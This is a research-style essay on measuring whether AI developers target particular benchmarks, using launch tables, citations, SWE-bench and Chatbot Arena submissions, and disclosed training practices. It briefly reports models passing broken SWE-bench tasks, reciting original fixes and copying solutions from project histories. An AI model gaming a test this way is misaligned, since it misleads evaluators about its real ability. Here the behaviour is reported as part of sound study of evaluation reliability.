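Launch tables cover a few hundred benchmarks at most, but larger collections exist. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines leaderboards, output from testing software and community contributions into one record of about 102,000 results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Much of the work was matching names, since the same model may appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4" in different sources. *Evaluation Cards* files each score under a benchmark family, a benchmark, a subset and a scoring rule, so analysts can choose which level to count at.

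Counting a benchmark's results in this collection would be a poor way to measure targeting, because most of the results don't come from developers. In the agentic category, which covers tests of tasks that take many steps, the developer was the only source of scores for 15.1% of model-benchmark pairs, compared with 12.5% for general benchmarks and 0.8% for safety benchmarks. A benchmark can have thousands of entries because outside testers run it routinely or because the researchers imported its leaderboard. The collection records who reported each result, so an analyst can keep only the developers' own.

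The collection may be more useful for checking the outcome. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations reported the same metric for the same model, the results differed by more than the 5% threshold that Reuel and colleagues set, and readers can rarely find out why. Both developers and outsiders reported results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. For these pairs, the developers' entries included none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on answer length, while the outsiders' entries included 16.6% of them.

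This can distort a comparison that takes both dose and scores from developers. Suppose outsiders run a benchmark with standard settings until a developer adds it to its launch table and reports a score from more favourable settings. If those settings add 4 points, the benchmark score rises by an extra 4 points just as its dose goes up, even though the ability it measures hasn't changed. Using scores from one outside tester throughout would avoid this.

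### When reporting and targeting come apart

Some benchmarks probably stay in launch tables because customers and rivals expect them. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, may be one. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of its text-only chemistry and biology questions. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the benchmark's mentions came after this criticism. Timing partly explains that figure, since the benchmark was new that year and nearly half the year remained. The mentions show that developers kept reporting a test with known faults, but not whether they trained for it, used it as a rough guide or simply ran it once before launch.

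Targeting can also go unreported. Lambert's estimate that laboratories work on about 50 tests and publish a subset implies that many targeted benchmarks have a dose of zero in launch tables. The 2025 dataset contains a cruder warning: 27 of the 139 releases highlighted no benchmark at all, and it would be absurd to conclude that their developers had targeted nothing. (Some were base models, which developers train further before offering them as products.)

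In their August survey, *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 had the best reported score on SWE-bench Pro, at 79.2%. According to them, Anthropic published no scores on three other coding tests in the survey: DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Vibe Code Bench. A count of appearances would give those three a dose of zero from Anthropic, even though work on coding could raise all four scores and Anthropic may have used any of the four tests during development.

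Tests that developers build themselves are especially hard to classify. Baack and colleagues found 36 benchmarks that a developer helped create and then used on its own model, and OpenAI alone highlighted 10 of its own. If no rival adopts such a test, a two-developer rule puts it in the low group, even if its creator worked hard on it.

Developers also publish system cards, long documents on a model's risks and safeguards, where a benchmark may appear to show that a danger is small rather than to compete with other models. Baack and colleagues excluded such documents and found no benchmark for bias, harm or safety among their 231. Desai and colleagues' list, by contrast, includes BBQ for GPT-5 and two Claude models, and WMDP for Grok 4.1. Adding system cards to launch tables will therefore bring in a different kind of benchmark.

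Developers may not want a higher score on these tests. Desai and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer 1,000 questions from WMDP. It refused 666, and they marked refusals as wrong. A company that trains its model to refuse will therefore lower its score on WMDP. The lower score will look like evidence that targeting slows progress if an analyst treats WMDP as targeted and expects a rise.

Across models, accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy could therefore rise because models reason better, without any work on bias. Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, is harder to classify because it is meant to measure both capabilities and risks. A high score in a system card could be a warning, but a company that sells to security teams would also have reason to aim for one.

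An analyst could handle this by recording where each score appeared and dropping tests that developers report only as evidence about risk. This would miss cases where a developer works hard on a dangerous ability and describes the result as a safety finding.

### Tables appear after the training is over

A launch table is published after the model is finished, so an analyst who uses it to date the start of targeting will pick too late a date. Suppose an ability improves by 0.50 a year until January 2025, when developers start to target its benchmark, which raises the rate to 0.70. The first model to benefit comes out in October, and the benchmark first appears in a launch table then. For simplicity, assume that the analyst can observe the ability continuously.

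An analyst who treats October 2025 as the start of targeting and compares the months of 2025 before and after it will find a rate of 0.70 in both periods and conclude that targeting has no effect. If the earlier period also includes 2024, its average rate is 0.59 and the estimated effect is 0.11, about half of the true 0.20.

Shifting the dose back by a fixed period, such as nine months, would correct the timing in the example but not in real data, because the delay differs between companies and models. A fixed shift also can't distinguish benchmarks that developers targeted before launch from those they decided to include when they saw a good result.

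### What changed in 2026

Baack and colleagues found that in 2025, mathematics, coding and general reasoning tests already made up a shrinking share of the benchmarks developers highlighted, while tests of agents became more common. All 12 benchmarks they classed as strategic planning were published that year.

By August 2026, the tables of the leading models featured quite different benchmarks. Agarwal and Jain surveyed GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. Three of the four reported BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web. None reported MMLU, the mathematics test MATH-500 or the older programming tests HumanEval and MBPP. OpenAI also stopped using SWE-bench Verified for internal evaluation. Wang and colleagues report that the company cited tasks with unreliable grading.

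Developers outside the leading group still used the older tests. The Indian company Sarvam AI reported 90.6 on MMLU and 98.6 on MATH-500 for its largest model. Counting such companies would give these tests a substantial dose in 2026, although the leading developers had dropped them from their tables.

Desai and colleagues list MMLU for seven of their 11 releases, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Claude models from February 2026, while Agarwal and Jain find it for none of their four frontier models six months later. The two samples have no model in common, so they could both be right if developers dropped the test in between. For GPT-5.4, released in March, Desai and colleagues already list the harder MMLU-Pro instead.

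Differences in naming may explain more than timing does. MMMLU is a translation of MMLU into other languages. Baack and colleagues counted the two separately and ranked MMMLU 8th among closed models in 2025, but MMLU only 35th. Desai and colleagues list MMLU for seven releases, six of which are closed models, so they may have counted MMMLU as MMLU. They may also have found the original in system cards, which Baack and colleagues did not search. Either way, the original English test had probably become rare in the launch tables of leading closed models well before August 2026.

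MMLU's dose depends on whether it is counted together with MMMLU. The combined benchmark is among the most heavily reported at the frontier in early 2026, but MMLU falls into the low group if the two are counted separately, even though work on one would very likely raise scores on the other.

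## Evidence from citations and leaderboard submissions

Launch tables show what a small number of companies chose to advertise. Citations and leaderboard submissions cover far more benchmarks and go back more than a decade, but most come from people who don't work at the companies that build the leading models.

### Turning citations into a dose

No central record shows which benchmarks people run. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026), a study of safety tests for language models, therefore measures adoption partly by each benchmark's total citations and average citations per day since release. Both counts exclude self-citations.

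Total citations favour old benchmarks, and average citations per year hide changes over time. If one benchmark collects 20, 80 and 200 citations in its first three years and another collects 150, 100 and 50, both have 300 in total and average 100 a year. In the third year, however, the first gets four times as many as the second. To explain progress in a particular year, an analyst should use citations from around that year.

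Percentage growth in a benchmark's citations can show when interest began to rise quickly, but it exaggerates small gains from a low starting point. A new benchmark that goes from 2 citations a year to 10 has grown fivefold, while an established one that goes from 400 to 600 has grown by only half, despite gaining 25 times as many citations. Growth also reflects the size of the field. If researchers publish 30% more AI papers, a benchmark cited in the same share of papers will get 30% more citations. Dividing each year's citations by the number of AI papers published that year corrects for this.

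### What a citation can mean

Most papers that cite a benchmark don't run it. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues checked 365 randomly chosen papers that cited one of 20 language or vision datasets (*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, 2022). Only a small fraction reported any result on the dataset, and 14 (3.8%) reported a new best score. The 3.8% figure understates how many of the papers involved targeting, because a team can work hard for a record and miss it. But the papers without a result mostly mentioned the dataset in passing, criticised it or used it for something else.

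The share of citing papers that ran the benchmark probably differs between benchmarks. If 30% of the papers citing one benchmark ran it, and only 10% of those citing another did, then at equal citation counts three times as many papers ran the first. Reading a sample of each benchmark's citing papers would correct for this, but the sample has to be large. The 365 papers come to about 18 per dataset, which is too few to estimate the share for any one dataset.

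Even papers that use a benchmark may have little to do with the ability it was built to measure. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) found in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* that only 7.5% of papers on generating images used datasets made for that purpose. Many used datasets built for other tasks, such as ImageNet, so a count of papers using ImageNet includes some that did not try to classify images.

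### A few datasets get most of the use

Koch and colleagues drew their data from Papers With Code, a website where contributors and keyword searches linked papers to the datasets they used. The site sometimes counted a paper as using a dataset just because it mentioned the dataset's name, so the researchers dropped pairs where the paper and dataset had no task in common. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if the papers in a field use all datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one.

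By 2020, the median field had a coefficient of 0.60. A field with five datasets would have this value if 68 papers used one dataset and 8 papers used each of the others. The coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020 after adjusting for each field's size and age, though it rose more slowly in language research. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

This makes a dose-response comparison fragile. In the example with five datasets, the dose has only two values, 68 and 8, so the regression slope depends entirely on the gap between one dataset and the average of the other four. Anything else unusual about the popular dataset becomes part of the estimated effect. Ott and colleagues compared 20 popular datasets with 20 unpopular ones. Half of the popular datasets had a first or last author from a top company or university, compared with a fifth of the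 unpopular ones. Seven of the popular datasets and none of the unpopular ones had their own leaderboard, so submission counts may not exist for benchmarks with a low dose.

### Citations mostly describe academic groups

*Frontier Lag* (2026) examined thousands of academic papers that evaluate language models and recorded the most capable model in each. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, was still the most common one in the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. In 810 of the 8,775 papers from 2025 (9%), the best model was GPT-3.5 or older. When such a paper cites a benchmark, it raises the dose for 2025 but provides no evidence of what developers did that year. Tests that the leading developers have dropped, such as MMLU, could easily keep collecting citations for years.

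*Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025) reports that most papers that discuss foundation models (large models that people adapt to many tasks) do not use one. Both papers are about which models academics use, so they are only indirect evidence about benchmarks, but they give reason to doubt that academic attention shows what frontier laboratories are working on.

Academics also run benchmarks for reasons that developers don't share. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) describe reviewers who ask for results on a well-known benchmark whether or not it suits the paper. They looked at papers with more than 500 citations on improving pretrained language models, and all of them used GLUE, a set of language tasks. Some authors will have worked for months to raise their GLUE score, and others may have run GLUE once to satisfy a reviewer.

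Citations were probably a better proxy for developers' efforts then than they are now. Companies described models such as Google's BERT in research papers, with benchmark results and references. The leading laboratories now announce most models in posts and system cards, which citation databases largely miss.

### Who submits to SWE-bench

A submitter has to run the test, so passing mentions and criticism don't affect submission counts. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What's in a Benchmark?*, looked up who was behind every entry on two SWE-bench leaderboards up to 18 September 2025. Lite, which has 300 tasks, had 79 entries, and Verified, which has 500 tasks, had 133.

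| Submitter | Entries | Distinct submitters | Best score on Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic groups | 67 | 8 | 67.6% |
| Academic spin-offs and partnerships with industry | 25 | 16 | 64.6% |
| Companies with fewer than 50 employees | 52 | 24 | 74.4% |
| Large publicly traded companies | 32 | 10 | 76.8% |
| Other companies | 22 | 11 | 75.2% |
| Open-source groups, individuals and unidentified | 14 | 8 | 74.6% |

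Academic groups are only 10% of the submitters but made 32% of the entries. Three of these groups made 39 of the entries on Verified. Several entries from August 2025 are the same simple agent, mini-SWE-agent, paired with different language models. Running one agent on ten models produces ten entries, even if nobody has tried to improve performance.

The number of submissions to SWE-bench is a reasonable proxy for the efforts of start-ups and other agent builders, but a poor one for those of frontier laboratories. Most of the best results relied on models from a few companies, above all Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, while many of the submitters were small companies that build agents on top of such models. If Anthropic trains its next model harder on fixing bugs, dozens of agents can improve without Anthropic submitting anything.

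The dates can also be misleading. Some entries on Verified are dated before its release in August 2024, because OpenAI's launch article included agents that were already on Lite and the leaderboard kept their old dates. In 2025, submitters largely moved from Lite to Verified, and by September the newest entry on Lite was almost three months old. Anyone looking only at Lite would wrongly conclude that interest in automatic bug fixing had fallen sharply.

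An entry also doesn't show how many attempts came before it. Martinez and Franch note in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) that submitters don't have to disclose how they obtained their results.

### The best of many attempts

The top score on a leaderboard tends to rise with the number of submissions even if no system improves, just as a developer's score rises when it keeps the best of 34 useless changes. If the scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of n independent scores is

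expected best = μ + c(n) × σ

where c(n) depends only on the number of scores. The table assumes a mean of 60 points and a standard deviation of 3.

| Submissions so far | c(n) | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60.0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 64.6 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 65.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 67.5 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 68.2 |

If the systems on two leaderboards are equally good, a leaderboard with 100 submissions will on average have a top score 2.9 points higher than one with 10. A correlation between the number of submissions and the top score is therefore not evidence that targeting speeds progress until the analyst corrects for this effect.

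The effect on yearly progress depends on how fast the total number of submissions multiplies. Going from 10 to 20 submissions adds 1.0 point and going from 100 to 200 adds 0.7, so a benchmark that steadily receives many submissions gains no false advantage after its first year. One that goes from 10 to 100 within a year gains 2.9 points. The distortion is largest when a benchmark suddenly becomes popular, which is also when an analyst would look for an acceleration effect.

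Counting record-breaking results instead doesn't help. If 100 equally good systems arrive one after another, an average of 4.2 of them will beat all earlier scores by luck. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, collected 1,552 record improvements on 435 benchmarks, an average of 3.6 each. Much of that was surely real progress, but we can't tell that from the number of records alone. In their fitted model, the fourth improvement on a benchmark is typically less than half the size of the first, measured in log-odds, but improvements that come from repeated luck also shrink in this way.

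Luck explains only part of the spread between submissions. On SWE-bench Verified, the median score was 46.6% and the best was 76.8%, a gap much too large to be chance alone. If systems differ in quality, the best of 100 will tend to be better than the best of 10, so the additional attempts are one way attention speeds progress. The correction should remove only the part due to chance.

The simplest way to do so is to test the winner again. If half the variance in the table's scores is due to chance, the winner among 100 submissions, with 67.5 points, will score about 63.8 on average in a second test. The retest should use new questions, because a system can also be lucky in which questions the benchmark contains.

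Dehghani and colleagues compare extra access to a test set with buying more lottery tickets, but they cite evidence that the harm can be small in practice. Studies that built new test sets for popular datasets found less overfitting than theory allows, and a study of classification contests on the website Kaggle found no significant overfitting from repeated use of the test data. Chance probably matters more on small tests like Terminal-Bench, which has 89 tasks.

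An analyst who can't retest the winner could subtract c(n) × σ from the winner's score, where σ is the chance part of the spread, but would need to know n, the number of attempts. If all of the spread is chance and each of 10 public submissions is the best of 10 private ones, there were 100 attempts. A correction based on 10 would remove 4.6 of the 7.5 points of luck and leave 2.9.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

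The number of private attempts can be large. Chatbot Arena lets developers test unreleased models under anonymous names. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) sampled Arena contests between January and March 2025 and worked out who had developed the anonymous models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues found 27 private variants from Meta on Arena in the period shortly before Meta released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. The start-up Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. The researchers consider these counts conservative because they exclude Arena's specialised leaderboards. Meta had another 16 variants on the vision leaderboard, for a total of 43. A count of public entries would have missed every variant that Meta and Google decided not to release.

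In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, did not dispute the figure of 27 variants, and the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* keeps it. LMArena objected to the charge of favouritism, saying that any developer may test as many variants as the system has room for, and that large laboratories submit more because they build more models. It also said that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, including vision models, which was two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

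The other dispute is about how much a developer gains by testing many variants and publishing only the best. The estimates differ so much mainly because they assume different spreads between variants, as the formula above shows.

| Source of the estimate | Variants tested | Gain in Arena points | Implied standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, summary | 10 | about 100 | 65 |
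| Singh and colleagues, main text | 20 | about 50 | 27 |
| LMArena | 50 | about 11 | 5 |

The two figures from Singh and colleagues describe the same simulation and can't both be right, since more variants should bring a larger gain. LMArena says Singh and colleagues chose the spread in the simulation arbitrarily. LMArena assumes 3,000 votes for its own figure and argues that the gain disappears as new votes come in.

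Singh and colleagues also tested the live leaderboard by entering two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlap, but the margins also show how much scores can vary by luck. If the margins, which are about 20 points either way, are the usual 95% intervals, the standard deviation is about 10 points. The best of 27 equally good variants would then score about 20 points too high. Adding as many new votes as that variant already had would reduce the excess to 10 points, and adding nine times as many would reduce it to 2.

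In practice, differences between variants' scores reflect real differences between the models as well as luck. Two versions of a larger Cohere model, for example, scored 1097 and 1059. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Choosing a variant that voters really prefer does make the product more appealing to them, though it may not improve the model's general ability.

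Arena's current rules address the inflated scores but not the hidden attempts. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena's policy as updated in April, gives a model tested anonymously a preliminary score until enough new votes arrive after its release. Developers can still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw any variant. Arena also gives them conversations from these tests to help them improve their models. Private variants probably show what large developers work on better than citations or public submissions do, but the available count covers one company's leaderboards for three months, and outsiders can't routinely update it.

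### Records move only when someone submits

The best reported score on a benchmark can stay flat while models improve at the ability it measures. Ott and colleagues write that the score may stop rising because the technology has stalled, the score has reached its ceiling, or researchers have lost interest. If models improve by 10 points a year on two benchmarks, but researchers submit to one every month and to the other only once every three years, the second will show no progress in most years. An analyst will then find a strong link between submissions and progress that is due only to how often researchers ran the tests. To avoid this, the same outside tester would have to run each new model on both benchmarks.

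Missing data can also make the effect of targeting look too small. Of the 3,765 benchmarks that Ott and colleagues collected from Papers With Code, only 51% had results from three or more dates, and an analyst can hardly estimate the speed of progress on the rest. If neglected benchmarks get new results mostly when someone has made a breakthrough, the neglected benchmarks that stay in the sample will have progressed unusually fast, which narrows the measured gap between them and targeted benchmarks.

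The collection is incomplete. Ott and colleagues estimated from their sample of citing papers that Papers With Code contained about a third of all record results. That estimate depends on just 14 papers, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere between 20% and 54%.

The outcome data also have to cover the developers whose targeting the dose measures. Ho and colleagues left the many agents built for SWE-bench Verified out of their capability scale because systems tuned to one benchmark would have distorted the estimates. That makes sense for measuring general capability, but an analyst who combined those scores with the number of SWE-bench submissions would probably underestimate the effect of targeting, because the start-ups' work would raise the dose but could not directly affect the outcome. The leaderboard's top score does include their work, but it is also partly luck because it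 is the best of many attempts.

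## Evidence from what developers say about their training

Developers sometimes disclose what they did in training, whether in technical reports, in launch posts or through the people who run a benchmark. These statements are the most direct public evidence of targeting, but they are scarce. Without them, an analyst has to guess from launch tables, citations and submissions. The disclosed practices range from training on a benchmark's own examples to giving one kind of test less weight than before.

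### Training on a benchmark's own data

OpenAI disclosed in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had trained GPT-4 on examples from the training sets of two benchmarks to improve its mathematical reasoning. The benchmarks were GSM8K, which consists of school-level word problems, and MATH, which has harder competition problems. OpenAI held back some of the examples, and those it used were a tiny fraction of the training data. GPT-4 scored 92.0% on GSM8K, compared with 57.1% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI advised readers to treat GPT-4's score as falling between what an unprepared model and a model tuned for the benchmark would achieve.

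This was within the rules, but it still counts as targeting. Outsiders can't tell how much of the 35-point gain it caused, because GPT-4 was a much stronger model in general and the report gives no GSM8K score for a version trained without the extra data.

The same comparison is missing for a more famous result, the score of OpenAI's o3 model on ARC-AGI-1. This test is a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. OpenAI's models had taken four years to get from 0% to 5% when, in December 2024, an early version of o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), a post by the organisation that runs the test, OpenAI had trained this version on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles. ARC Prize scored it on 100 other puzzles that it doesn't publish, so memorised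 answers probably don't explain the score. But ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training and could not say how much the training had contributed.

In April 2025, OpenAI released a different version of o3 and said that it had not directly trained this version on ARC-AGI. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. The model returned no result for seven of the 100 puzzles at the medium setting, but solving all seven would have raised its score to only 60%.

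The remaining gap of almost 16 points may not be an effect of training on the puzzles. The two versions also differed in the underlying model, the computing available for each puzzle, the ability to process images and the tuning for chat products, any of which could explain the gap. The two posts also describe the training data differently. The later one refers to 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, which could include puzzles outside the training set.

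Small teams also train on a benchmark's own tasks. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, describes an attempt to teach a 14-billion-parameter model to fix software bugs by training it on about 280 tasks from SWE-bench. The attempt failed, so even targeting this direct doesn't guarantee progress.

### Training on tasks modelled on a benchmark

Most benchmarks have too few tasks to support reinforcement learning on their own. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the kinds of attempts that succeeded more likely. Developers therefore need many environments, each with a task, an isolated computer to work on and an automatic check of the result. SWE-bench tasks already have this form, since each pairs a real bug with tests that pass once the bug is fixed. *SETA* (2026), which builds environments for command-line work, describes three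 earlier collections (SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-smith) as extending SWE-bench to large-scale training.

*SWE-Universe* (2026), from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, reports scores before and after training on bug-fixing tasks. A smaller Qwen model rose from about 32% to 42.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. The 42.0% is the highest score during training, so it probably includes some luck. The comparison also can't separate the effect of bug-fixing tasks from the effect of more training of any kind. The team then applied the method to its flagship model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which scored 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified.

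Nvidia stayed even closer to a named benchmark. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), it prepared about 490,000 samples of command-line work. Around 226,000 were existing mathematics, programming and bug-fixing problems converted to command-line tasks, and the rest were new tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2, another company's model, produced example solutions using Terminus 2, the agent released with Terminal-Bench. Terminus 2 requires answers in a fixed format, with an analysis, a plan and a list of commands. If Terminal-Bench is later run with the same agent, part of any gain may come from familiarity with the format.

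Training on similar tasks makes it hard to tell which benchmark a developer was targeting. *Tmax* (2026) presents 13,565 environments for command-line work, and training on them raised scores on SWE-bench Verified and the AIME mathematics contest as well as on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) also claims that training on coding tasks improved results in mathematics and general reasoning. Such spillover would cause a comparison across benchmarks to understate the effect of targeting.

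### Choosing by the score, and naming it as a goal

A developer can also use a benchmark to make decisions without training on anything like it. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model from Zhipu AI (Z.ai), gives several examples. The team wanted the model to process long texts with less computation and compared the options on RULER, a test of finding and using information in such texts. At the longest length tested, one simple option lost 30 points. The design the team adopted lost only 0.35 points in a separate small experiment.

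The report also compares versions of another component using scores on GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval, among others. None of these tests is among the eight benchmarks in the report's opening chart. By August 2026, HumanEval had disappeared from the launch tables of the leading models that Agarwal and Jain surveyed, but GLM-5 shows that an old test can still guide development. This is a weak form of targeting, because Zhipu was probably using the tests to check that a more efficient design didn't make the model worse, rather than to set a record on them.

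Xiaomi plotted its model's scores on two versions of SWE-bench against the number of training environments used. The plot shows that the team measured these scores at many points in training, but not that the team used them to make any decisions.

Research teams often say which benchmark they are working towards. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) names Terminal-Bench 2.0 as its primary evaluation benchmark. A company that sells a general-purpose model has less reason to say this, since customers want a model that is good at their work, not at a particular test.

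### Less weight, and giving a benchmark up

Developers less often report optimizing less for a type of task. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, the launch post for a model released in February 2025, says the company "optimized somewhat less for math and computer science competition problems" and shifted its focus to tasks that reflect how businesses use such models. This description clearly covers AIME and probably covers LiveCodeBench. The remark implies that Anthropic still made some effort on competition problems, but gives no amount and no earlier model for comparison. It would also conveniently explain a lower score than a rival's. The post opens its results with charts for SWE-bench Verified and TAU-bench, a test of agents that deal with users and tools, which suggests where some of the effort went instead.

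A developer's decision to stop reporting a benchmark seems to be the clearest sign that it has stopped targeting it. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company no longer reported scores on the test and urged other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test explained the slow progress.

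It audited 138 of the 500 tasks, those that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, or 82 tasks:

- 49 had tests that demanded details the task description didn't require, such as a particular function name,
- 26 had tests for features that the description didn't mention,
- 7 had other problems.

These 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. If none of them were solvable and all the others were, the ceiling would be 83.6%, less than 3 points above the record. But the ceiling isn't firm, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning included an option that the hidden tests required and that a later release of the software had introduced.

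OpenAI looked for signs that models had seen the benchmark's answers. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced the original fixes or exact wording from the task descriptions for some tasks. This is evidence that the models had been exposed to the tasks, but not necessarily that their developers targeted the benchmark, because the tasks come from public software projects that many AI developers use as training data.

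OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (dated 8 July by The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). The best models' scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, classed 200 of the 731 (27.4%) as broken, while human engineers classed 249 (34.1%) that way. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

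The best model's score of 80.3% means it passed 587 tasks, but the engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. By the agents' count, it passed at least 56 broken ones. Some tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete fix passes, and in other cases a model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. A large part of the 57-point rise may still be real progress, but the published scores aren't enough to tell how much.

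The withdrawals are weaker evidence about targeting than they seem, though they could serve as a natural experiment. OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified, but it did not say that it had stopped training on similar tasks. Its customers still value bug fixing, so its work on that ability may not have changed.

### A scale for coding the statements

To use such statements in a dose-response comparison, an analyst has to turn them into numbers. The following scale is an illustration, not an established measure.

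| Score | What the developer has disclosed |
|---|---|
| 0 | It describes its training in detail, with no sign of work on the benchmark |
| 1 | It names the benchmark, or the particular kind of task in it, as a goal |
| 2 | It uses the benchmark's score to compare designs or training runs |
| 3 | It trains on tasks modelled on the benchmark |
| 4 | It trains on the benchmark's own data |

Each entry gets the highest level that applies, or stays blank if the developer publishes no details of its training. Anthropic's remark about competition problems would get a 1, with a note that the effort had fallen. A withdrawal would get a date but no separate score. The table gives scores for three benchmarks, each for one model.

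| Benchmark | Model | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3, early version | OpenAI trained on 75% of the public training puzzles | 4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Nvidia trained on command-line tasks with solutions produced through the benchmark's agent | 3 |
| RULER | GLM-5 | Zhipu compared designs by their scores | 2 |

The ARC-AGI-1 entry for the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 should be "at most 3". OpenAI denied training directly on the puzzles, but it could still have trained on similar ones or used the score to make decisions.

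The scale ranks how directly a developer worked on a benchmark, not how hard it worked. OpenAI scores a 4 with about 300 puzzles, while Nvidia scores a 3 with 490,000 samples. An analyst should therefore not run a regression that treats each step on the scale as an equal increase in targeting. It is safer to treat the levels as separate groups and to record amounts of data or money in another column where developers give them.

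Two people should code the same documents independently, without knowing how fast each benchmark progressed, and note the sentence behind each score. The share of identical scores can be misleading, because most entries may be 0 and the coders will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Suppose the coders score 100 pairs of models and benchmarks and agree on 80. Each coder scores 70 pairs as 0, 10 pairs as 1, 10 pairs as 2, 6 pairs as 3 and 4 pairs as 4. If they had assigned these scores at random, they would have agreed on about 52 pairs. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.515)/(1 − 0.515), or about 0.59, so the coders achieved somewhat more than half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Weighted kappa counts a disagreement between 3 and 4 as less serious than one between 0 and 4.

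The rules must specify how to handle missing amounts. *Added Contamination Evidence from GPT4 Tech Report using String matching on GPT-4*, an entry for a public database of test data found in training sets, records the GSM8K and MATH training sets as 100% contaminated because OpenAI gave no figure. That must be too high, since OpenAI wrote that it had held back part of the data. Agreement between two coders would not reveal this error if both followed the same rule.

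### Why silence is not a zero

Readers trust a score less when the developer admits to targeting the benchmark. ARC Prize, for example, labelled the early o3 as "tuned" when it published the results. Developers can avoid this by saying nothing, so those that don't mention targeting have often done it anyway.

Suppose developers target 20 of 40 benchmarks. The targeted ones progress by 0.70 a year on average and the others by 0.50, so the true effect is 0.20. Developers admit to targeting only 8 of the 20. An analyst who counts every other benchmark as untargeted will compare these 8 with the remaining 32, which include 12 targeted benchmarks and progress by 0.575 a year on average, and will estimate an effect of 0.125.

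The error can also go the other way, because research teams are more likely to write up training that worked. If the 8 disclosed benchmarks progressed by 0.80 a year and the 12 hidden ones by 0.63, all 20 targeted benchmarks would still average 0.70, but the estimated effect would be 0.25.

Developers of open-weight models generally disclose more about training than developers of closed models. *Tmax* comes with all of its data, models and code, and the Olmo 3 team listed the tasks it used to make decisions. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI*, a transparency assessment of GPT-4, notes that the *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives almost no information about how OpenAI built its training data. The technical report's paragraph on GSM8K and MATH is an exception, and we can't infer from the lack of a similar paragraph on MMLU whether OpenAI targeted that benchmark.

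If an analyst counts a developer's silence about its training as no targeting, benchmarks that mainly open-weight developers work on will seem more heavily targeted than those that closed developers prefer, because closed developers disclose less. Closed models often hold the record, so the estimate of targeting and the best score would often come from different companies.

Denials are hard to verify. Since the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from public code, a developer could honestly say that it never trained on the benchmark even if its model had seen some of the answers. OpenAI's questioning method can detect a model that recites an original fix, but a model that recites nothing may still have seen the answers. The method also can't show whether a developer trained on thousands of similar bugs or kept the training run with the best score.

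### What internal records would settle

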